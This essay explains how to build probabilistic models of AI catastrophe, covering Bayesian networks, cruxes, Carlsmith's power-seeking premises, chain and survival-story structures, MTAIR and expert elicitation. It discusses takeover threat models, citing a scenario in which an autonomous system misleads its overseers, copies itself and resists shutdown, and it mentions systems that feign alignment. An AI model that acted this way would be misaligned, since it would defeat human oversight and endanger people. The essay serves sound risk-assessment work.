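# Building probabilistic models of AI catastrophe, and whether a list of cruxes can replace them

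## What a probabilistic model of AI catastrophe is, and what a crux is

A probabilistic model of AI catastrophe uses probabilities to connect uncertain conditions, such as whether advanced AI systems will pursue goals their developers did not intend, to a disastrous outcome. Readers can compute an overall chance of disaster from the conditions and probabilities, and if they disagree with the result, they can look for the probability they would change.

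That second use matters because direct estimates are far apart. Herrington's *We made a map of the doom debate* puts the computer scientist Yann LeCun's estimate of the chance of extinction below 0.01% and Roman Yampolskiy's above 99.99%. Large gaps persist even among people who discuss the question together. For *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues brought together worried specialists, who gave a 20% chance of an AI-caused existential catastrophe by 2100, and sceptics, who gave 0.12%. Most of the sceptics were superforecasters, generalists with a strong record on short-range questions.

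Many of the worries behind such figures resemble a scenario that Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) described in September, in which a highly autonomous system misleads the people in charge of it, spreads copies of itself and cannot be switched off. But "catastrophe" has no fixed meaning in this literature. In *Conditional Trees*, McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues (2024) asked whether the human population would fall below 5,000 before 2100 with AI as a proximate cause. Herrington's online tool lets each user choose the danger and the number of years. Two percentages are comparable only if they refer to the same outcome over the same period.

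### Credences and how they combine

All of these percentages are credences, meaning probabilities that express how strongly someone believes something. Frequencies are different because they can be counted. A company can record what share of its staff click on a fake email, but nobody can record in what share of worlds AI ends badly. Credences must still follow the rules of probability, so someone with a credence of 0.3 in a claim must have 0.7 in its denial. A bookmaker could offer a person who breaks these rules a set of bets that each look fair to them but together lose money whatever happens. Over many questions, about three in ten of the events that a well-calibrated forecaster puts at 30% come true.

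A conditional probability is the probability of one thing on the assumption that another holds. The notation is P(A | B), read "the probability of A given B". Modellers like conditional probabilities because they are often easier to judge than the overall figure. Whether governments would clamp down after a serious AI accident is a question about politics, and people can bring some experience to it. Two rules then put the pieces together:

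- The probability that A and B both hold is P(B) × P(A | B).
- The probability of A is a weighted average of P(A | B) and P(A | not B), with P(B) and P(not B) as the weights.

### Nodes, arrows and tables

A Bayesian network applies these rules to many conditions at once. *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026), a white paper from the University of California, Berkeley, describes it as a combination of nodes and edges. Nodes stand for variables and the states each can take, and edges are arrows showing which variables influence which. A node may have several states. In one of the paper's examples, the variable is the quality of an AI-generated attack payload, and "expert-level" is a possible state. The nodes in the example below have only two states, true and false.

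If an arrow runs from one node to another, the first is a parent of the second. A node without parents needs only a plain probability. Every other node needs a conditional probability table, which lists its probability for each combination of its parents' states. The arrows must not form a loop.

Four nodes are enough to show the machinery. Every number here is invented, and the result is not a forecast.

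- M: advanced AI is misaligned (it has goals its developers did not intend) and seeks power.
- W: a serious public incident involving AI occurs.
- R: governments impose strong restrictions on AI.
- C: catastrophe.

One arrow runs from M to W, since misaligned systems are more likely to cause an incident. Another runs from W to R, since incidents push governments to act. Arrows also run from M and R to C, since a misaligned system could cause a catastrophe and restrictions make that harder.

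| Node | If its parents are | Probability that it is true |
|---|---|---|
| M | (no parents) | 0.3 |
| W | M true | 0.6 |
| W | M false | 0.2 |
| R | W true | 0.5 |
| R | W false | 0.1 |
| C | M true, R true | 0.1 |
| C | M true, R false | 0.4 |
| C | M false, R true | 0 |
| C | M false, R false | 0 |

The two zeros exclude every catastrophe that doesn't involve misaligned AI, such as one caused by terrorists using an obedient system. A serious model would include these, but leaving them out keeps the arithmetic short.

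Suppose first that M is true. Restrictions can then follow an incident, with probability 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.30, or arrive without one, with probability 0.4 × 0.1 = 0.04. Adding the two gives

P(R | M) = 0.30 + 0.04 = 0.34.

So if AI is misaligned, restrictions are in place with probability 0.34 and absent with probability 0.66. The chance of catastrophe is the average of the two cases:

P(C | M) = 0.34 × 0.1 + 0.66 × 0.4 = 0.034 + 0.264 = 0.298.

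Catastrophe cannot happen without M, so the overall figure is

P(C) = 0.3 × 0.298 = 0.0894, or about 8.9%.

The table has nine numbers. Without the arrows, we would need the full joint distribution, which gives a probability for each of the sixteen combinations of the four nodes. That takes fifteen numbers, because the probabilities add up to 1 and the last follows from the rest.

The model needs six fewer numbers because it leaves out two arrows. There is no arrow from M to R, so the model assumes that once we know whether an incident has happened, learning that the AI was misaligned makes restrictions neither more nor less likely. There is also no arrow from W to C, so an incident bears on catastrophe only through its connections with M and R. Adding both arrows would mean R needs four numbers instead of two and C needs eight instead of four, which brings the total back to fifteen. Each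 missing arrow is a claim about the world that may be false. For example, a government might well react more harshly to an incident if investigators traced it to a system with aims of its own.

Larger models are feasible only because of this reduction. Specifying the joint distribution of twenty yes-or-no nodes takes 1,048,575 numbers. If no node has more than three parents, the network needs at most 160.

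### Observing a node and setting it

Information can travel against the direction of the arrows. Suppose someone has not followed the news and hears only that strong restrictions are now in force. What should they believe about M? Bayes' rule gives the answer:

P(M | R) = P(R | M) × P(M) / P(R).

P(R | M) is 0.34, from above. The same steps for a world without misaligned AI give 0.2 × 0.5 + 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.18. So P(R) = 0.3 × 0.34 + 0.7 × 0.18 = 0.228, and P(M | R) = 0.102 / 0.228, or about 0.45. The news of restrictions has raised the credence in misalignment from 0.30 (the prior) to about 0.45 (the posterior). It is indirect evidence of misalignment, because restrictions tend to follow incidents and incidents are more common when AI is misaligned.

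Now suppose the same person is a head of government who imposes the restrictions by decree, without waiting for an incident. Their credence in M should stay at 0.30. Signing a decree does not make AI systems misaligned, and since the decree did not depend on an incident, it is not evidence that one occurred. The notation for setting R from outside the network is do(R). To compute with it, one deletes the arrows into R, fixes R as true and leaves the rest of the network unchanged.

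The two operations agree for a node without parents. For other nodes they can give different answers, and confusing them can make a policy look useless or harmful because it tends to be adopted in bad situations. Commercial forecasting tools have started to make this distinction. FutureSearch's *Forecast Conditional Scenarios*, the documentation for one such product, directs users to one function for how the world might turn out and another for conditions they control.

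Setting a node makes sense only if the arrows represent causes. In many useful diagrams, an arrow means only that one thing is evidence about another, so these diagrams support observation but not intervention. A full causal model is more ambitious because it tries to cover the main routes to catastrophe, with arrows that represent causes and every probability filled in.

### Three meanings of "crux"

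The alternative to a full causal model is to look for the few questions that the answer depends on. Such a question is called a "crux", a word that became common in this field in large part through a technique for handling disagreements that the Center for Applied Rationality, a training organisation, developed. LessWrong's *Double Crux* defines a person's crux as a fact that would change their conclusion if they believed differently about it. A double crux is a crux for both parties. In the example given, two people disagree about whether it is safe to swim in a lake. One thinks there are crocodiles in the water, the other thinks there are none, and either would change their mind about swimming if they changed their mind about the crocodiles.

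Estimates of AI risk usually shift gradually rather than flip like that, so a question can be more or less of a crux. How much of a crux it is also depends on what it is supposed to change.

**A crux for one person's estimate** is a question whose answer would considerably change that person's probability. M is an obvious crux in the four-node example, since the answer would move the estimate from 8.9% to either 29.8% or zero. McCaslin and colleagues looked for cruxes that would be settled sooner. One that experts rated as informative was whether, by 2030, AI systems would do something like bar at least 5% of a country's voting-age citizens from a national election, or freeze assets affecting at least 1% of its population for over a year. The study's measure, the value of information, weights the size of the change by how likely each answer is, so an event that would greatly raise people's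 estimates but almost certainly will not happen scores low.

**A crux for a disagreement** is a question that accounts for much of the gap between people's estimates. If a second person accepts every number in the table except M, which they put at 0.03, their probability of catastrophe is 0.03 × 0.298, or about 0.9%, a tenth of the first person's. M explains the whole gap. How governments respond to incidents affects both estimates but explains none of the gap, because the two people agree about it. Herrington's tool makes this sort of comparison for any two sets of credences. In one worked case, when the person with the lower estimate raised a single probability from 10% to 15%, their total moved 2.2 percentage points towards the other person's.

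Some disagreements are harder to fit into a network. *Why They Disagree*, a working paper from the business school INSEAD, sorts the premises of arguments about AI risk in a popular podcast into definitional, factual, causal and moral ones. If two people mean different things by "catastrophe", no evidence about incidents or restrictions will make their probability estimates agree.

**A crux for a decision** is a question whose answer would change what someone does. EA Forum's *Crux* gives the example of a person who works on AI safety because they expect transformative AI within the next few decades, and who would work on other problems if they stopped expecting it.

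The three do not always coincide. If a legislator will vote for restrictions when the chance of catastrophe is above 0.5%, the two people in the example, at 8.9% and 0.9%, would advise the same vote. M is the crux of their disagreement, but learning whose credence in M is more reasonable would not change the legislator's vote. Conversely, learning which of two safeguards works better may barely change anyone's overall estimate but still determine which one to fund.

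### From a map of disputes to quantitative models

Attempts to diagram the routes to AI catastrophe go back at least a decade. *A Model of Pathways to Artificial Superintelligence Catastrophe* (2016) used fault trees and influence diagrams from engineering and decision analysis to show how an AI that repeatedly improved itself could escape human control, and where people could intervene. It left quantifying the model to later work.

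*Clarifying some key hypotheses in AI alignment* (Cottier and Shah, 2019) contains the diagram that most shaped the search for cruxes. Cottier and Shah thought that researchers had made many arguments for AI risk without making clear why someone would favour one over another, so they mapped the disputed hypotheses behind those arguments. The diagram's boxes hold questions, such as whether AI capabilities will jump suddenly or whether a catastrophic failure would be nearly impossible to see coming. Arrows connect the questions to the scenarios and research approaches that their answers support or count against. The arrows mark "flows of evidence or soft relations" rather than strict implication, and the diagram contains no probabilities.

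The diagram was also selective, as its authors pointed out. They left out premises that people in AI safety mostly accept, and concentrated on AI systems that work against humans. When a reader suggested that an arrow should point to a different box, they replied that this connection was too weak for the diagram's "clutter budget". They agreed with another reader that whether AI developers will be careful by default, a question missing from the diagram, "seems like a real crux". Both exchanges point to a difficulty with any short list, because somebody has to judge what is minor before there is a calculation to check the judgement against.

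The MTAIR project set out to turn the map into a model that could be used for calculations. Its summary report, *Modeling Transformative AI Risks (MTAIR) Project* (2022), presents a much larger model in software that can take probability estimates. The Forecasting Research Institute, where McCaslin and Rosenberg did their studies, instead asked people which questions would change their minds and measured by how much. The resulting "conditional trees" are simplified Bayesian networks whose links don't have to be causal.

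Since 2025, researchers have published a burst of more formal risk modelling, much of it about misuse. Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025), in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, define a risk scenario as a logical sequence of causal steps from a hazard to a harm, and give a procedure for quantifying the steps. A companion paper, *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025), applies this method to cyberattacks. It estimates expected annual losses when attackers have the best current AI and when they have AI that reaches the maximum score on the chosen benchmarks. The Berkeley white paper proposes using Bayesian networks to decide when such risks have become intolerable. It predicts that, for now, researchers will build small or medium-sized networks for narrow questions. Herrington's map, produced at the training programme AI Safety Camp in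 2026, is among the few recent efforts to model the whole catastrophe at once, and it uses a tree with only four branching points.

*Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026), which shares three authors with the white paper, is the broadest survey of the difficulties. It reports on a workshop for 22 experts in AI safety, cybersecurity, probabilistic risk modelling and AI governance, and collects open questions without trying to settle them. Its authors, from organisations including the Institute for Security and Technology, Berkeley's Center for Long-Term Cybersecurity and the non-profit SaferAI, hosted the workshop because the European Union's AI Act, California's law SB 53 and the commitments that companies made at the 2024 Seoul summit all call for assessments of large-scale risk but largely leave open how to do them. The code of practice under the EU Act,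 for example, calls for "state of the art" methods without defining them. The workshop covered catastrophic misuse of AI in cyberattacks and in chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and part of the risk of losing control of AI.

### Whether a few questions could be enough

Even if a few questions largely determine an estimate, the rest of the model may still be useful. In the four-node example, someone could skip the network and state just two credences, 0.3 that AI is misaligned and seeks power and 0.298 that catastrophe follows if it is. They would get the same 8.9% from two numbers instead of nine. But they would have to estimate the 0.298 by intuition, whereas the network calculates it from five simpler judgements. They also couldn't say anything about restrictions, because they have left out R.

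A list of cruxes may also lose how the questions bear on one another. *Conditional forecasting as model parameterization* describes the Forecasting Research Institute's method in *Roots of Disagreement* as asking many conditional questions about a single outcome. It suggests that a forecaster could also put their own probabilities into another person's whole model structure and see what result it gives.

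Comparing the two approaches takes three standards, and a method can do well on one of them and badly on another.

*Accuracy* would ideally mean that the probabilities match what happens, but nobody can check this for catastrophe itself. As Jackson and colleagues point out in the workshop report, the models exist to help people avoid the events that would validate them. Accuracy therefore has to mean two weaker things: good calibration on related questions that resolve sooner and, for a shortened model, an answer close to that of the longer model it replaces. Passing the second test shows only that shortening added little error, since the longer model may also be wrong.

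*Tractability* covers the work of building a model, filling it in, running it and keeping it up to date. Adding parameters creates more work than it may seem. The workshop report notes that five parameters have ten pairs that might be correlated, while ten have forty-five. At the low-effort end, McCaslin and colleagues found that their interviewees could learn the basics of conditional trees in about ten minutes.

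*Usefulness for decisions* means that the output helps someone choose between options. The total does not always have to be accurate for this. Two models can give very different estimates of expected annual damage and still rank the same three interventions in the same order, and the workshop report counts that agreement as a good sign. A correct ranking is much less help to a regulator who has to decide whether a system has crossed a fixed limit, because that decision depends on the number itself.

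## Choosing the structure: chains, trees and networks

The structure of a model of AI catastrophe consists of the conditions it includes and which of those conditions influence others. Modelers have to choose this structure before they can assign probabilities, and it limits the questions they can use the model to answer. The four-node example has no node for terrorists, so changing its nine numbers can't make it useful for studying terrorism.

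### Working back from the outcome

Model builders usually work backwards from a fixed outcome and date. They ask what would have to happen just before the outcome, then ask the same about each answer until they reach conditions they are willing to estimate directly.

In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, Carlsmith (2021) chose to model existential catastrophe by 2070, loosely defined as an event that drastically reduces the value of the futures open to human civilisation. He picked 2070 because he and many of his readers could expect to live to see whether he was right. Other definitions bring in other causes. The philosophers Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne count extinction, partial extinction and a serious loss of autonomy. Vredenburgh, commenting on their work, argues that they should also count a world in which people survive but AI systems take so many resources that human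 lives become miserable. A model builder who accepts her addition needs a node for competition over resources, even if that competition never kills anyone.

Each node then needs a definition clear enough for an observer to tell whether it has come true. "AI becomes dangerous" is too vague. One of Carlsmith's conditions is clearer, because it requires misbehaving AI systems to cause more than $1 trillion of damage in total, or about six times the cost of Hurricane Katrina. Even so, he doesn't think his conditions are precise enough for a prediction market, and he warns that too much precision can exclude scenarios that belong in the model. His threshold, for example, would exclude a scenario with $900 billion of damage. In the four-node example, W ("a serious public incident") would need a similar threshold and also a time limit, since an incident that happens after governments have acted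 can't have caused them to act.

A modeller can check for missing arrows by taking two nodes and asking whether news about the first would still change their estimate of the second if they already knew the second node's parents. If so, the model needs another arrow or a further node that influences both.

The last step is to look for missing routes. *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) lists what a complete scenario should name: the initial hazard, the necessary conditions, the intermediate events in causal order, the barriers that may hold or fail, and the final harm. Published lists of AI risks can serve as a second check. One divides catastrophic risks into malicious use, an AI race, organisational risks and rogue AI, while another has misuse, misalignment, mistakes and structural risks. The four-node example covers only rogue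 AI from the first list and misalignment from the second. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) reviews a number of these lists, though, and describes their coverage and categories as fairly subjective.

### Carlsmith's six premises

The simplest structure is a chain, in which each step presupposes all the earlier ones. Carlsmith's argument is the standard example. It concerns what he calls APS systems, which have advanced capabilities, make and carry out plans, and are strategically aware. Having advanced capabilities means that they outperform the best humans at some tasks that bring power, such as scientific research, political strategy or hacking. Being strategically aware means that their plans draw on a reasonably accurate picture of what gaining power over people would achieve. Carlsmith worries that such systems will seek power if their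 objectives are wrong, because power helps with almost any objective.

| | Premise (by 2070) | Credence, if all earlier premises hold |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | It becomes possible and affordable to build APS systems | 65% |
| 2 | There are strong incentives to build them | 80% |
| 3 | It is much harder to build APS systems that would not seek power in unintended ways than ones that would, but that still look attractive to deploy | 40% |
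| 4 | Some deployed systems seek power in unintended ways and cause over $1 trillion of damage | 65% |
| 5 | This power-seeking grows until it permanently disempowers nearly all of humanity | 40% |
| 6 | The disempowerment is an existential catastrophe | 95% |

Multiplying the credences gives

0.65 × 0.80 × 0.40 × 0.65 × 0.40 × 0.95 = 0.051, or about 5%.

In May 2022 Carlsmith raised his overall estimate to more than 10%. His note gives no new probabilities for the premises, so readers cannot tell from it which ones he had reconsidered.

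Carlsmith's reasons are more informative than his numbers. He gives premise 2 a 20% chance of being false, mainly because collections of specialised systems might do most of the work that seems to require a planning agent. He is least sure how to think about premise 3. A misaligned system might look attractive because it pretends to be aligned, but he regards that as a fairly specific behaviour that developers will be watching for. Premise 4 could be false because smaller accidents come first and people respond to them. On premise 5, he sees a very big difference between $1 trillion of damage and the end of human control.

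The multiplication is sound even if the premises are not independent. Each credence is conditional on the earlier premises, so the product is the probability that all six hold. But a catastrophe could also happen without all six. Someone might deploy a dangerous system by accident, or build one out of scientific curiosity when the incentives were weak. Carlsmith therefore treats his figure as a lower bound for catastrophes from power-seeking AI, and would add a percentage point or two for such cases. He leaves out catastrophes in which AI gives too much power to the wrong people.

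The total is also unstable. It ranged from about 1% to about 40% when he used low and high values for the premises, and his central estimate moved between 1% and 10% depending on his mood and what he had been thinking about.

One of the main objections to the argument concerns the instrumental convergence thesis, which has no row in the table. The thesis holds, roughly, that agents with very different goals will find many of the same things useful, including power. In *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, Thorstad (2026) contends that the argument depends on a strong version of the thesis, and he concludes that none of the leading defences establishes a version strong enough. Carlsmith's premises 3, 4 and 5 all rely on this idea. Anyone Thorstad persuades therefore has to lower several credences and judge each reduction separately, because the chain has no single credence for the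 thesis itself.

### Do long chains push estimates down?

Many people distrust chains because of what Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, called the multiple-stage fallacy. Arbital's *Multiple stage fallacy* illustrates it with a forecast by the statistician Nate Silver. In August 2015 Silver listed six stages that Donald Trump would have to pass to win the Republican nomination and gave him at most a 50% chance at each, or no more than 2% overall. By late March Trump had passed four stages. On Silver's reasoning, Trump's chance should then have been 25%, but prediction markets put it at 75%.

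A low estimate in August might still have been reasonable. According to Arbital, Silver's more likely mistake was to keep 50% for the last two stages even assuming Trump had already won the first four. If Trump had won those, he would probably be a stronger candidate than Silver had thought, so his chances at the remaining stages should be higher.

The four-node example shows how much this kind of mistake can cost. Suppose that someone turns it into a chain: AI is misaligned, a serious incident occurs, governments fail to impose strong restrictions, and catastrophe follows. With the invented numbers from before, the chain gives

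0.3 × 0.6 × 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.036, or 3.6%.

If a modeller mistakenly replaced the 0.6 with the overall chance of an incident, 0.3 × 0.6 + 0.7 × 0.2 = 0.32, the result would drop to 1.9%.

The correct 3.6% is still far below the network's 8.9% because the chain covers only one route to catastrophe. Catastrophes with no preceding incident add 4.4 percentage points, and those that happen despite restrictions after an incident add 0.9. Arbital lists neglecting alternative routes as another source of low answers.

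Another problem is that people tend to avoid extreme probabilities. If six steps each deserve 95%, the product is 74%. Someone who thinks 95% sounds overconfident and writes 80% for each step gets 26%. A motivated sceptic can also lower the product by adding more steps.

Yudkowsky concluded that nobody should use the method, and cited the blogger jefftk's estimate for cryonics (freezing people after death in the hope of reviving them) as an egregious case. In *Multiple Stage Fallacy?*, jefftk (2016) replied that his probabilities had been conditional from the start, and that he used a single chain because he saw only one main route to revival. He put the chief alternative, physically reviving the body, below 0.1%. He conceded that it is hard to imagine the earlier steps having happened and adjust the later probabilities fully. The first version of his model also had so many "other" categories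 that together they gave a 75% chance of failure. Still, he thought the method helps in general. He gave the example of businesses that estimate step by step what share of visitors will become customers, which in his experience works a lot better than guessing the total directly.

Carlsmith adds that a bias in one method does not show that another is better. Someone who estimates the probability of catastrophe directly, or in two steps, may overlook how many things have to happen. He tested his own six-premise argument by regrouping it into three premises, with credences of 65%, 35% and 20%, which again gives about 5%. He recognises that this is weak evidence, because he was already used to thinking in terms of the six premises.

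The mechanisms are real, but there is little evidence that they usually produce low answers. Silver's forecast is a single case, which Yudkowsky picked because it went wrong, and jefftk's business example comes from a setting where people can check their estimates against thousands of customers. A chain can also end in a high probability. In *Comments on Carlsmith's “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”*, Soares gave the three regrouped premises probabilities of 85%, 95% and 95%, which multiply to about 77%. He suspected that even these figures were too low, partly because of the multiple-stage fallacy.

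Because Carlsmith and Soares used the same structure, it is easy to see where they disagree. Soares's total is about seventeen times Carlsmith's. His higher credence that APS systems will be feasible by 2070 contributes a factor of only 1.3. His view of how hard alignment is contributes a factor of 2.7, and his view of whether misaligned systems would go on to disempower humanity contributes 4.75.

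### Counting the ways to survive

Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne turn the exercise around. They start from the assumption that powerful AI will destroy humanity and ask what could prevent it. Vredenburgh describes their four answers, which they call survival stories:

- *Technical plateau*: technical limits prevent AI systems from becoming capable enough, or numerous enough, to be a threat.
- *Cultural plateau*: people could build such systems but ban them.
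- *Alignment*: the systems exist, but their goals do not lead them to destroy humanity.
- *Perfect safety*: some systems have dangerous goals, but safety measures always stop them.

Each story matters only if the earlier ones fail, so the probability of destruction is the product of four chances of failure. If each story has a 30% chance (an invented figure) of coming true once the earlier ones have failed, the probability of destruction is 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7, or 24%.

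This is the same arithmetic as Carlsmith's. Each of his premises can fail, and each failure is a way to survive. He makes the reversal in an appendix, where "it won't be feasible to build APS systems" gets 35%, "there won't be strong incentives" gets 20%, and so on, for a 95% chance of avoiding this kind of catastrophe. The two models differ in how they treat omissions. Carlsmith's total counts any route to disaster he overlooked as safety, while the four-story model counts any missing route to survival as destruction. Adding a fifth story with a 30% chance would lower the 24% to 17%. A chain of premises therefore tends to give a lower bound on the risk, while a list of survival stories tends to give an upper bound.

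The upper bound holds only if each story ensures survival, which Vredenburgh doubts. She borrows the philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh's distinction between decisive and accumulative risks. Decisive risks come from an abrupt event caused by a few powerful agents, such as a nuclear war. Accumulative risks resemble a financial crisis. AI spreads through many connected institutions and gradually weakens them, until they collapse under a shock they would once have survived. A technical plateau does not remove that risk, because systems below the plateau may be enough to do the damage.

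Her argument is also relevant to the arrow from W to R in the four-node example. An accident can frighten governments into action if the danger is decisive. But a system slowly losing resilience may absorb every shock until it reaches a tipping point, so there may be no frightening accident while there is still time to act. Vredenburgh recommends monitoring instead, similar to the stress tests that central banks now run.

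Estimates can still be biased low when the model is built around survival. Someone who gives each of the four survival stories a 50% chance ends up with a 6% chance of destruction, because all four must fail. The bias reverses only if survival requires a long run of successes. If humanity has to get through twenty years without anyone deploying a disastrous system, and has a 98% chance each year, its chance of survival is only 67%. Whether this is a better description than Carlsmith's depends on whether one success, such as a lasting technical solution, ends the danger or every developer has to succeed every year.

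### Trees, networks and influence diagrams

Engineers have long had other structures for this kind of problem, and Touzet and colleagues show how several might apply to AI. The table compares the main ones.

| Structure | What it can express | Where it has trouble |
|---|---|---|
| Fault tree | Which combinations of failures are enough to cause one bad event | Causes that several failures share; partial influence; timing |
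| Event tree | What can follow from one starting event, in order | The number of branches grows quickly; each new starting event needs its own tree |
| Bayesian network | Partial influence, shared causes, and reasoning from effects back to causes | Feedback loops; large tables for nodes with many parents |
| Influence diagram | The same as a Bayesian network, plus decisions and how good or bad each result would be | Feedback loops; people have to agree on values as well as probabilities |

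A fault tree begins with the bad event and works backwards through AND and OR gates. For the four-node example, catastrophe would need misaligned AI AND one of two things: restrictions are absent and the system succeeds, OR restrictions are in place and the system gets around them. From such a tree, analysts can read off the "minimal cut sets", the smallest combinations of failures that cause the event, which tell them where to look first. The simplest way to calculate with the tree treats the basic events as independent. Here that is wrong, because restrictions are more likely when AI is misaligned. If we ignore the connection and use the overall probability of restrictions, 0.228, we get

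0.3 × (0.228 × 0.1 + 0.772 × 0.4) = 0.099, or 9.9%, instead of 8.9%.

An event tree runs forwards, in this case from misaligned AI. It branches on whether there is an incident, then whether there are restrictions, then whether there is a catastrophe. Four of its eight paths end in catastrophe, and their probabilities add up to the network's 8.9%. Analysts often use the two kinds of tree together, with an event tree for the sequence and fault trees for the safety systems that may fail along the way. A "bow-tie" diagram combines them, with the causes of a central event, such as people losing control of a powerful AI agent, on the left and its consequences on the right.

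Bayesian networks are most useful when one condition affects several others. Carlsmith's explanations suggest two such conditions in his chain. Competition between developers affects premise 3, by making them more willing to deploy doubtful systems, and premise 4, by pressuring cautious companies to follow reckless ones. The quality of society's response to early failures affects premises 4 and 5. Someone who becomes more pessimistic about competition has to remember to change two numbers in the chain, whereas in a network they would change one node and the effects would carry through. But a network needs more numbers. Premise 4 needs one in the chain, but a node with three yes-or-no parents needs eight.

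An influence diagram adds two kinds of node to a network. A decision node stands for a choice, and a value node records how much each result matters. We could turn the four-node example into an influence diagram by making R a government's decision and adding a value node that weighs the downsides of restrictions against the harm of a catastrophe. This structure suits someone who wants to choose an action as well as forecast what will happen.

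### Feedback and timing

The rule against loops, which also applies to influence diagrams, is a serious limitation when modelling AI catastrophe. Carlsmith expects serious AI failures to lead to recalls, new laws and perhaps international agreements. These would change how companies build the next systems, and so change the chance of further failures. Including this feedback in the four-node example would require an arrow from R back to W.

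The standard solution is to give each period its own copy of the nodes, so that the arrows always point forward in time. An incident this year affects restrictions this year, and these affect incidents next year. Suppose the four-node example had two rounds of incidents and restrictions before a possible catastrophe. If the later incidents depended on M and the earlier restrictions, and the later restrictions depended on the earlier restrictions and the later incidents, the model would need seventeen numbers instead of nine. More periods would need more numbers, unless the builder assumes that the same probabilities apply in each. Touzet and colleagues also describe a method called System-Theoretic Process Analysis, which represents controllers and feedback directly. An analyst looks for control actions that would be unsafe, such as a company's automated filter approving a dangerous request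 while the human override is delayed. The method is good at finding scenarios, but someone who wants a total probability still has to quantify them by other means.

Timing can matter even without a loop. Carlsmith's chain has a deadline but no dates for the individual steps, so it cannot represent a race between a catastrophe and a solution that would prevent it. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that in the worlds where the four-node example ends in catastrophe, it would strike in 2045, 2055 or 2065, and researchers would find a complete solution to misalignment in 2050, 2060 or 2070. All nine combinations are equally likely. A modeller who uses only the middle dates, 2055 and 2060, will conclude that the solution always comes too late and leave the total probability of catastrophe at 8.9%. But the solution comes first in three of the nine combinations, so including the spread lowers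 the total by a third, to 6.0%, without changing any of the example's nine original numbers. Cutting the probability of misaligned AI from 0.3 to 0.2 would have had the same effect.

This is a reason to put more effort into structure, which gets less scrutiny than numbers do. An omitted node or a missing date is harder to notice than a questionable 40%, and estimating the remaining numbers carefully won't make up for it. Structural uncertainty is uncertainty about which structure is right, as opposed to which values to put in it, and a model's ordinary range of results leaves it out. For example, Carlsmith's range of 1% to 40% comes from changing his credences within a fixed list of premises.

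Structure doesn't always matter more. Soares and Carlsmith differ by a factor of seventeen on the same three premises, a much larger difference than the race makes in the example. Extra detail also adds assumptions. The race assumes that the solution arrives complete on a certain date and that time is the obstacle, when the real obstacle might be money or a shortage of skilled people. A chain without dates avoids mistakes about delay because it can't answer questions about it. A model should include the extra detail only if the question requires it. Six premises may be enough to find out whether the risk is nearer 5% or 0.005%, but the model needs dates to find out what a ten-year delay would achieve.

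### MTAIR and automated extraction

*Modeling Transformative AI Risks (MTAIR) Project* tries to include most of the debate. It divides the subject into modules, each containing its own nodes and arrows. They cover:

- analogies, such as human evolution, and general prior beliefs about intelligence;
- the technologies that could lead to high-level machine intelligence;
- how capabilities might then advance, including self-improvement and sudden jumps;
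- learned optimisation, the possibility that training produces a system which pursues goals of its own;
- the effect of different kinds of safety research;
- the ways in which things could finally go wrong.

The model's final stage distinguishes two kinds of failure. In one, a single system or a coalition gains a decisive advantage over the rest of the world. In the other, people lose control gradually, and no one seizes power. The model also includes two ways developers can prevent misalignment. They can align a system before it becomes powerful, or keep it correctable and fix problems as they appear. Carlsmith's chain combines most of this into premises 3 to 5.

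The arrows in MTAIR's map do not generally represent causes. For example, an arrow can run from an analogy with evolution to a node about AI progress, although evolution does not cause AI progress. This makes the map better at representing how people argue, but using it to test a policy requires first checking which arrows are causal.

The MTAIR team finished much more of the structure than of the numbers. In 2021 it was still working on the qualitative map, and the quantitative part was mostly a plan to ask experts for probabilities, sample repeatedly from their answers, and calculate the chance of each catastrophe scenario. The software that followed in 2022 accepts probabilities but does not provide a forecast. MTAIR's achievement was to map how the disputes are connected, which took an extensive literature review and discussions with experts. It did not test whether so large a model would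 give better estimates than Carlsmith's six numbers.

A later project, AMTAIR, aims to reduce the labour by having a language model turn written arguments into networks. It works out the structure of the argument first, then the probabilities. Separating these steps makes sense because a person can correct a wrong arrow before any numbers depend on it.

Carlsmith's report shows why the second stage needs checking as well. It contains four versions of the same argument, which between them use 35% for three different claims. In the short version, it is the credence that aligned systems will be much harder to build. In the reversed versions, it is the credence that APS systems will not be feasible by 2070, and in the longer of these it is also the credence that deployed systems will not seek power on a damaging scale. A program that attached the number to the wrong claim would still produce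 a network that runs and gives a plausible total. Someone has to compare each node with the text to catch the mistake, and even a perfect match would show only that the network represents what Carlsmith believed in 2021.

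## Filling in the probabilities

A finished diagram contains no numbers. Modellers can fill some rows of its tables by counting, for example, how often staff at large companies open malicious attachments. For most rows in a model of AI catastrophe, they have to ask people for estimates, and the answers depend a good deal on how they ask.

### Asking experts for a number

Elicitation is a structured procedure for obtaining probabilities from people. One common version is the IDEA protocol, short for "investigate, discuss, estimate, aggregate". In *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation*, Murray, Papadatos and colleagues (2025) tried it on a single step of a cyberattack, in which a criminal group that has already tricked its way into a large company's systems tries to develop and deploy malware there. Professional forecasters had put the group's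 chance of success at 25% without help from AI. The experts estimated how much a language model would raise that chance, given the hardest challenge the model could solve in Cybench, a set of 40 hacking challenges.

A full elicitation runs roughly as follows.

1. The organisers define the question so that everyone answers the same one, with thresholds, dates and background conditions.
2. They train the experts, who may know a lot about malware and little about probability, with short calibration exercises.
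3. Each expert works alone and gives the lowest plausible value, the highest plausible value, a best guess, and a confidence that the truth lies within the range. Asking for the range first makes it harder to settle on a number and then draw a narrow band around it.
4. The experts see one another's answers and discuss them. The aim is to clear up ambiguities and share evidence. They do not have to agree.
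5. Each expert answers again, alone.
6. The organisers combine the second answers.

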